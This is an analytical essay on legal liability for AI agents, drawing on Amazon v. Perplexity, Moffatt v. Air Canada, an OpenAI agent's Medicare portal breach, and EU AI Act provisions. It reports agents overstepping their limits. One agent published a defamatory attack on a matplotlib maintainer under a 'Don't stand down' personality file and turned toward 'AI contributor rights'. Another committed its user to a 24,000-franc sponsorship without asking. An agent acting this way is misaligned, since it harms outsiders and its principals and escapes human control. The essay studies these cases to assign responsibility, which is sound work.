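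Amazon sued Perplexity in the federal district court for Northern California on 4 November 2025. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA provision it used required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and that Perplexity obtained information and caused a loss of at least 5,000 dollars.

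Amazon added that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, and that attackers could hijack it. The blog Educated Guesswork separates these complaints from the one about the user-agent string. The distinction is useful because a customer could knowingly accept worse delivery or a security risk to their own account, whereas the disguise affects Amazon directly. Amazon can't enforce a rule about agents it can't recognise.

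Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Perplexity also accused Amazon of suppressing a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling (Jones Day, 2026).

### The customer's permission and Amazon's

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She accepted that customers had let Comet into their accounts but held that this did not necessarily mean Amazon had authorised the access (The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*). The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it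 took effect.

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power let people manage several social media accounts in one place, and its members gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, but Power kept connecting through others. The court held that Power's access after the letter was unauthorised, even though the members still agreed to it. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and enters the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank can throw out even though the friend gave permission.

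A customer can decide who may spend their money and read their order history, but Amazon sets the terms for using its store, and neither can give permission on the other's behalf. Even if Amazon allowed every agent, an agent would still need a customer's authority to buy anything.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that Comet did not bypass any access control, because the account holder had already opened the account to it. This is a good argument against saying that Comet broke in, but it depends on a login entitling customers to use any software they like, which Amazon denies in its terms.

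### The Ninth Circuit's answer

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the case is that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes Tung as adding that much would depend on "the proper analogy".

On 4 August 2026 Tung and the two other judges rejected that picture and lifted the injunction. They didn't decide whether the customer's permission was enough. They asked instead who had accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity needed no permission for something it hadn't done. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the reasoning had three steps:

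1. Perplexity did not communicate with Amazon's servers directly. Only the customer's browser did.
2. Perplexity did not access them by using the Assistant as its tool either. The customer gained entry, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry.
3. The Assistant could not be the one that gained entry, because the statute covers access by a person.

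On the last point, the judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA applies in both criminal and civil cases, and Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

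The second step is the weakest. Perplexity's servers chose the actions that the Assistant carried out, and a person who directs each move of a machine would normally count as using it. The judges could answer that the customer started the Assistant and was also using it, but that would only show that it had two users, not why only one of them accessed Amazon.

The result also depends heavily on where the software runs. Wilson Sonsini advises companies with similar products to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's websites. If Perplexity moved the browser onto its own servers, a customer could ask for the same kettle, the same model could choose it, and Amazon would receive the same order, but Perplexity would be in much the same position as Power. In *Aereo*, the Supreme Court didn't let such technical differences decide a copyright case.

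A test based on whose machine made the connection is easier to defend under the CFAA, because the act punishes entry into a computer. It would make a poor general test of responsibility for what an agent does, and the judges didn't offer it as one. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left tort claims open. They also didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had shown the necessary loss, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to a company that enters a site itself.

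On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The suit went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that those servers did more than the appeal judges assumed, the judges' reasoning may no longer fit the facts.

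### Contract terms and the shopper

Amazon now relies more on contract law. The appeal judges had said in a footnote that their ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. The day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who tried to shop through Muse saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

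Amazon says that Muse also does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that these details are kept in secure storage, where the agent can use them without reading them. If Muse connects to Amazon from Meta's own computers, Meta could not rely on the first step of the Perplexity ruling.

A contract claim is easiest to bring against the shopper, who accepted the terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity isn't responsible. Amazon could fairly close the account of someone who knowingly breaks its rules. Blaming a shopper for the user-agent string would be harsher, since Perplexity chose the string and few people know that their browser sends one. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon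 identify and block the Assistant.

### Is the Assistant a conduit for its user's wishes?

Perplexity comes close to arguing that it only passes on what its users want. The Digital Services Act's conditions for a conduit are a useful test of that argument, especially those on who starts a transmission and who selects its contents, although the Act was not written for shopping agents.

If a customer opens a kettle's page and tells the Assistant to buy it, Perplexity has a fairly good case for calling itself a carrier of somebody else's message, because the customer started the purchase and chose both the shop and the product. If the customer asks for "a good kettle under 40 dollars", Perplexity's model picks the product and perhaps the seller and delivery option. Perplexity can't plausibly call itself a carrier in that case, because its model has selected nearly everything in the order except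 the price limit.

The Ninth Circuit's answer would be the same for both requests, because the customer's browser contacts Amazon either way. The customer can therefore be the one who accesses Amazon's site while Perplexity is responsible for a choice the Assistant makes there. For example, if the Assistant systematically chose kettles from sellers that paid Perplexity, Perplexity could not defend those choices on the ground that the customer had accessed the site.

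The blog Internet Cases draws a further test from *Aereo*, under which an operator may be responsible if it built its system to produce the prohibited result, even if a person started the process. Perplexity built the Assistant to shop in other companies' stores, but shopping is lawful, so this alone shows little. The August 2025 update is better evidence for Amazon. If Kaba's account is accurate, Perplexity built that version to defeat a particular block, which customers' shopping requests do not explain.

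### When a machine's act binds its user

The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for somebody else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent's acts bind the principal if the agent has actual authority, or apparent authority, which exists when the principal has led the other side to believe that the agent may act. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways.

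Legislatures wrote separate rules for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about the terms. The drafters explained in their comments that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

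If Comet orders the wrong kettle, the customer has therefore probably bought it. The uniform act lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. That doesn't obviously help someone whose own program made the mistake. Amazon takes most kettles back, but the same error could be expensive with a non-refundable flight.

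Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a costlier mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the buyers, whose programs had also acted automatically, had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing it. They found no knowledge of such a mistake and held Quoine in breach of contract.

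This approach suited programs that always do the same thing with the same input. It fits a language model less well, because the developer can't foresee each purchase and the customer who starts the agent hasn't programmed anything. The UN's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that countries can enact, attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Under that rule, a shop might have to check before shipping an order of 400 kettles to a private household.

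Under these rules, responsibility in the cancelled-contract variant of the supplier check would fall first on the manufacturer. It used the assistant to manage its contracts, so the cancellation would normally count as its own act in a dispute with the haulier. The manufacturer could then try to recover its losses from the software vendor, whose product confused the two companies. The contract-software company has the best claim to be a mere carrier, because it only carried out a well-formed request from an authorised account. Asking for consent was also the vendor's job, because it supplied the user's application.

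### Air Canada's chatbot

Shops and airlines also use AI systems to answer customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused the application.

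In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that its answers were no different from information on a static page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. A California statute now bars the related defence that an AI acted autonomously.

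The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Rivers didn't consider whether a company that supplied the chatbot might share the blame. It still gives the haulier's side a useful argument, because a business that presents an AI system as its own can't easily deny responsibility for what the system tells people.

Both tribunals refused to treat software as a person, yet Air Canada lost and Perplexity won because the cases differed in who was using the software. Air Canada used its chatbot to speak for the airline on its own website, and Moffatt only asked it a question. Comet's customer and Perplexity were both using the Assistant, and the Ninth Circuit attributed the access to the customer.

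### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

No outside user prompted this access, so OpenAI can't argue, as Perplexity did, that the real visitor was a customer. If software is a tool of whoever uses it, the agent was OpenAI's tool. But that doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI told it to enter the portal, because an agent given a harmless task can choose a forbidden way of doing it.

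Australia's *Criminal Code* treats people as causing unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. That test would cover running an agent more easily than the Ninth Circuit's idea of entry does. But the basic offence also requires that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If OpenAI's staff did neither, there may be no offender, and any claim would have to rest on something like carelessness in how they set up, restricted or monitored the agent.

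The Australian government didn't find out for three months, and OpenAI may have had no clear statutory duty to tell it what the agent had done. Australia's *Privacy Act* requires the organisation that holds people's personal information to notify them of a serious data breach. If the portal held such information, that organisation would ordinarily be the public body responsible for the portal, which can't report a breach it hasn't discovered. The act places no general duty on an intruder to report the breach. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state, but incidents in the loss-of-control category qualify only if they caused death or bodily injury.

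## An agent that published an attack, and experiments in tracing failures

When the Medicare breach came to light, it was clear whose agent was responsible. In February 2026, an agent with no known owner published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the software library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, but the surviving records still don't show whether a human ordered the attack.

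### Two hours in February

Matplotlib is a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers were struggling with poor contributions written by AI, so they required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code. Shambaugh explained this policy in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts, which is partly preserved on Longterm Wiki.

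The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model work unattended, keep a memory between sessions and act through online accounts. OpenClaw was about two weeks old. The agent's own account, *Two Hours of War* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. The agent took up an open request to make matplotlib slightly faster, changed three files and measured a 36% cut in running time.
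2. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was meant for human contributors.
3. The agent searched GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, for Shambaugh's own contributions. It found similar speed improvements, including one of 25% that the project had accepted.
4. It wrote "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and published it on its website, which GitHub also hosts.
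5. It posted a link under the closed submission. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and tried again.

In about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice. He says it also presented invented details as fact. Those details would matter most in a US defamation suit, because guesses about someone's motives usually count as opinion.

Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners and had spent longer describing it than doing it himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use anyway. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up, and had to retract the article.

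### The operator's account

The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Then its operator published a statement, which Shambaugh reproduced on his website, The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had orders to find bugs, submit fixes, blog frequently and manage its own schedule. When it reported someone's comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional".

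OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session and may edit. Rathbun's file called it a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also included a rule against being an "asshole". The operator didn't know when those two headings were added, so either the operator or the agent may have written them. The file contains nothing like the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

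Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the activity data he published on The Shamblog. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a human giving orders, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time.

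On these accounts, four parties had some part in the attack:

| Party | What it chose | What it knew | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gave the agent accounts, a blog and orders to reply without asking | Denies seeing the attack beforehand, but knew of the complaints afterwards | The attack, by reviewing posts, and later activity, by switching the agent off |
| OpenClaw's authors | Let agents act on a schedule and edit their own personality files | Could probably foresee harmful posts, but not this one | Unreviewed publication, by requiring approval by default |
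| Model suppliers | Supplied the models, which the operator switched between | Each saw only part of the agent's work | The drafting, if the model in use had refused |
| GitHub | Hosted the code, the comments and the agent's website | Nothing suggests that it knew in advance | Continued access to the post, by removing it |

GitHub is the easiest to classify because it stored a customer's text, as web hosts do. Section 230 would probably protect it in the United States, and the hosting safe harbour would protect it in the EU until it knew of illegal content. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The operator would have trouble denying responsibility "in part" by arguing that a model supplier's software wrote the words, because the operator had set up the blog and told the agent to post without asking.

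The suppliers' position is uncertain because nobody has established which model wrote the attack. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write something similar if asked through their websites. A model asked only to blog about a rejected contribution might have had less reason to refuse.

### The Davos sponsorship and Yao's three types

In another case, an agent harmed the person it was working for. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about 31,000 dollars) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes these facts from a New York Times report.

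The law of electronic agents would decide whether the sponsorship bound Heyneman. Yao instead asks who should pay for the harm under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and defamation. Yao's answer depends on how the software's actions relate to the human's plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit together and each responds to what the other does. Yao thinks AI systems only imitate this, but well enough for users to relax their supervision.

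Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and divides collaboration according to who is following whom:

| Interaction | Yao's example | Closest human case | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A calculator or search engine | A defective product | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks a warning |
| Collaboration: the AI carries out a person's task | The Davos sponsorship | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
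| Collaboration: a person follows the AI's advice | *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, or the developer if the interface hid the need to check |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot that moves towards encouraging self-harm | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer, without proof of fault |

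A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by putting four questions to the log:

1. Had a human set a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Was it high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking?

Although Heyneman never approved the Davos sponsorship, it counts as collaboration because sponsoring the event is a way of getting into it. The developer may be liable if the system had no spending limit and didn't ask for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

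Yao places the stages of Rathbun's case in different categories: the operator's original instructions are collaboration, the writing of the attack is a move towards drift, and the publication is collaboration again because the agent took a legally risky step without asking. The operator's liability then depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may still be mainly liable if the system could publish such claims without review.

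The classification depends on what the attack was for. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, which would make the attack a means to the operator's goal. But the agent's list of next steps included documenting incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights", which looks like a new goal, and so like drift. Under the contractor comparison, a court would examine what the operator controlled and approved, whereas under drift the operator is no longer liable for the agent's conduct. Yao wanted to spare courts from investigating a machine's intentions, but they would have to do something very similar to classify this attack.

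The drift category could also reward neglect, because an operator who never checks on an agent can more easily claim that it drifted. The best answer is Yao's point about freedom knowingly given, which should count heavily against someone who told the agent not to ask.

The comparison with contractors also has a weakness. Someone injured by a contractor can sue the contractor, but an AI agent has no money, so Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable instead. For open-source software, that may mean a few volunteers. Yao accepts that insurance or a compensation fund may work better where the liable party can't pay.

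### Approval and evidence

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would have four duties:

- **Confirmation.** Before a high-risk action, the agent describes it and gets the user's approval.
- **Transparency.** The interface shows sources and uncertainty when somebody might rely on the agent's advice.
- **Grounding.** During long tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals.
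- **Logging.** The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before certain technical operations. Yao wants similar checks before an agent makes payments or publishes factual claims about people. Users might get used to clicking "approve", a problem that Yao says still needs testing. Rathbun's operator might well have approved the attack without reading it, but the approval would still have been strong evidence against the operator.

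No such evidence exists for Rathbun. The public has GitHub's activity records, the agent's posts, and the operator's statement with a copy of the personality file. It doesn't have the operator's messages, the models' inputs or the file's earlier versions. GitHub's records are the most reliable of the public sources because they were kept by GitHub rather than the operator, but they cover only what the agent did on GitHub.

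The agent's own statements are poor evidence, like the chatbot's claims about itself in Starbuck's suit. In one comment it wrote that its operator had given it guidance after the incident, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh found curly apostrophes in the operator's statement and straight ones in the agent's posts. This suggests that a person typed the statement in a word processor, but it doesn't show what that person had told the agent a week earlier.

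Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging. This could work well against a company that sells agents, since it has assets and a reputation to protect. But an anonymous person with a private virtual machine can delete everything, and a court can't hold missing logs against a defendant nobody has identified. Shambaugh therefore calls for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners.

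### Finding the step that caused a failure

Someone has to interpret even a complete log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents share a task. For example, one agent might plan while another browses the web. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

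The experiments tested three methods: a model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found the mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log more likely to contain it. The best method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Models found the right agent more often when they read the whole log at once, and the right step more often when they went through it step by step.

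A court that accepted the named step would therefore have been wrong about six times in seven. The models in that experiment are now outdated, and specialised training has also improved results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTracer*, created training examples by re-running failed tasks with one step changed and by inserting deliberate faults into successful ones. A small model trained on these examples beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18%. Inserted faults make good training material because the researchers know what went wrong, whereas an investigator of a real incident doesn't.

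These results are also hard to apply to legal responsibility because an "agent" in Who&When is a component with a role, and one company may supply all the agents in a system. The annotators had to choose a single decisive step, but in Rathbun's case, reviewing posts before publication, a milder personality file or a refusal by the model might each have prevented the attack. The earliest chance to prevent it was probably during setup, before the agent had taken any step that a log of its run would contain.

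Hu and colleagues tried to predict failures while an agent was still working. Their software turned each step into a standard record of what the agent observed and did, which tool it used and what the tool returned. It reduced these records to a small set of recurring patterns and estimated the risk that the run would soon fail. On four sets of test tasks, including web browsing and customer service, all the trained monitors predicted failures much better than chance.

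One version produces human-readable states. In the web tasks, an unsuitable search query had a risk score of 0.51 and typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run. An early return to the homepage scored 0.86. An operator could use such warnings to pause an agent before it does something irreversible.

The monitors are much less useful for assigning blame. Hu and colleagues trace the unsuitable query to a tool developer who failed to set limits on searches, and a jump to an outside search engine to a platform operator who failed to restrict browsing. But the monitor only detects patterns that tend to come before failure. The query may have been bad because the model misread the task, and the experiment didn't test whether the suggested party was responsible. In the customer service tasks, one warning state covers agents that refused insurance requests that the rules didn't allow,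 so an agent may be flagged as heading for failure even though it followed its instructions.

### Tracing a sentence to a retrieved passage

For answers based on retrieval, an investigator may want to know which passage led the model to write a particular sentence. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published in 2024, removes different combinations of passages from the model's input and measures how likely the model then is to write the same sentence. It fits the results to a simple formula:

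score = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* stays in the input and 0 if it is removed, and *b* is the baseline. A large weight *w*ᵢ means the sentence depended heavily on passage *i*.

Removing passages shows which of them influenced an overview. Checking citations doesn't show this, because a cited page may support a sentence that the model would have written anyway from its training, or that an uncited page prompted. The comparison that the Munich court expected of Google shows only whether the sources support the overview.

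In the supplier check, the method should work well on the false page. Without the trade-news article, the model would probably not call the haulier insolvent, so the article would get a large weight. The case of the merged companies is harder because both pages were accurate and the mistake was in how the model combined them. Suppose the model writes the false sentence with a probability of 0.90 when it has both pages, 0.40 without the page about the haulier, and 0.02 without the page about the insolvent firm. Removing the first page lowers the probability by 0.50, and removing the second lowers it by 0.88. An investigator who treated influence as fault would therefore blame the publisher of a true insolvency report.

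The method also can't explain the deleted sentence, because the filter acted after the model had finished. The haulier couldn't run the test itself, because it would need the passages the model had received and access to the same version of the model, which the software vendor and the model developer control.

### What a provenance record would contain

Hu and colleagues want developers to build this evidence into agents from the start. Their proposal of May 2026 for "explicit provenance" calls for four kinds of record:

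- a map of the models, tools and other components, showing how they depend on one another and which party is behind each
- a structured account of every step in a run, made while the agent is working
- evidence of what each party knew, or should have known, about possible harms
- a statement, agreed before release, of each party's duties and its power to intervene

With such records, an investigator could have learned which supplier's model drafted the attack on Shambaugh and whether a message from the operator came first. If the records included old versions of the personality file, which Shambaugh asked to see, they would also show who added the heading "Don't stand down". If the supplier still offered the same model, the investigator could then estimate the heading's effect by removing it and running the agent several times to see how often it still attacked Shambaugh.

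Records can't settle what a party should have foreseen. Hu and colleagues leave that to human judgment, along with how much weight to give legal, moral and professional duties. Companies would agree on these weights for each use before release, and a victim like Shambaugh would have no say in them.

Before release, developers would have to test every combination of components that might operate together. But an agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so they could test only a small fraction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this burden favours large companies and slows down useful products. They reply that lack of trust is what holds agents back, and cite research finding that cities that put safety and transparency first got self-driving cars sooner. That may persuade a company selling agents to banks, but it gives a hobbyist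 with a free program little reason to keep records.

Keeping full logs also creates privacy risks. A full log of the Davos negotiation would include the businessman's messages as well as Heyneman's, and a full log of Rathbun's run would include the personal information the agent had collected about Shambaugh. Tamper-evident storage makes such material harder to alter but does not make it less sensitive. Splitting the work among suppliers, as Rathbun's operator did, limits what any one company learns about a user but also means no single supplier has the whole record. A developer could restrict access to the logs until a court orders disclosure.

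A more limited log would record only payments, publications and contract changes, along with the instructions and approvals behind them. It would have given investigators most of what they needed in the Davos and Rathbun cases. Investigators could not use it to explain why the assistant in the supplier check merged two companies, because they would also need the pages the model had read.

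## Lines drawn by statute: the EU AI Act and product liability law

Hu and colleagues want companies to agree on their duties before releasing an AI system. In the EU, two laws already set some of those duties, whether or not a company was a conduit. The AI Act regulates whoever supplies an AI system under its own name. Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, and from 9 December 2026 those products include software.

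### Models, systems and providers

The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the AI Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after release but doesn't have to. The Commission's non-binding guidelines split this definition into seven elements, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists as machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and interaction.

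Inference is the most useful element of the Act's definition of an AI system for sorting the layers behind an AI answer. A response cache that only matches identical requests probably isn't an AI system by itself because it doesn't infer anything, but a filter that uses a trained classifier does, and may be an AI system inside a larger one.

According to the Act's recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A company that builds a model into a product is the provider of the resulting system, whether it trained the model itself or gets it from another company under a contract. If the model is general-purpose, meaning that it can perform a wide range of tasks, its developer has separate duties, but the developer isn't the provider of every product that other companies build on the model.

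A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the supplier check, the software vendor is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. The Munich court called Google the provider of AI Overviews in this sense. The definition of a provider is less clear about outsourcing. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that somebody has to determine how much control a company needs over outside developers before it counts as having a system developed.

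### How Article 25 moves the duties

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and some AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- **Rebranding.** It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies can still allocate the duties differently by contract.
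- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system in a way that the original safety assessment didn't foresee. The change must affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose, and the system must still be high-risk afterwards.
- **Repurposing.** It gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

If a clinic repurposes an ordinary chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency, the clinic, until then a deployer, takes on a provider's duties.

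The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act spelled out this help. The original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in a chatbot's terms could therefore leave the clinic with all the duties and no right to the documents. That is fair to the chatbot company, which never offered a medical product, but the clinic may then be unable to comply.

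Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service, component or process it uses. (The 2026 amendments added models to the list.) The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its duties. If the supplier check were high-risk, the vendor would need such agreements with the search, filter and gateway companies as well as the model developer. But Article 25 doesn't determine which of them pays if the assistant harms somebody.

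Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. A provider that uses an open-source filter therefore has to find out for itself how the filter fails.

Changing a model is a separate matter from changing a system. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains the threshold in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. A company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A vendor that trains a model further on a few thousand medical conversations will stay far below that, so it is the provider of its own product but not of the model.

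The Commission has been slower to explain Article 25 itself. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, says that systems already on the market by those dates stay outside the rules until their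 design changes significantly. Those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Software, components and control

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that the EU wrote with physical goods in mind. The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. Its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product also counts as a manufacturer.

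Under the new directive, information is not a product, and the recitals give the content of e-books and media files as examples. Because much of what AI systems produce is text, a manufacturer might argue that a false answer is only information, like a mistake in an e-book. The better view is that an AI system that gives unsafe advice is software that works badly. It composes its advice for a particular person each time it runs, unlike an e-book, which has the same text for every reader. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet decided the point under the directive.

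A component is any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it. Components include related services, which are digital services that a product needs for at least one of its functions. One example in the recitals is live traffic data in a navigation system. Internet access doesn't count as a related service, because the manufacturer can't control it.

The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for a defective component if the manufacturer controlled how the component was integrated or connected. It has that control if it did the work itself, or authorised or consented to someone else doing it. Recommending a brand, or making a connection technically possible, isn't consent. A manufacturer also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates.

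The directive treats control very differently from the hosting safe harbour. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the platform's position was stronger because its software handled uploads without anyone at the company knowing what was in them. Under the directive, a manufacturer that connects a live data feed to its product can be liable for the feed even if nobody on its staff has read any of it.

### A triage assistant under both laws

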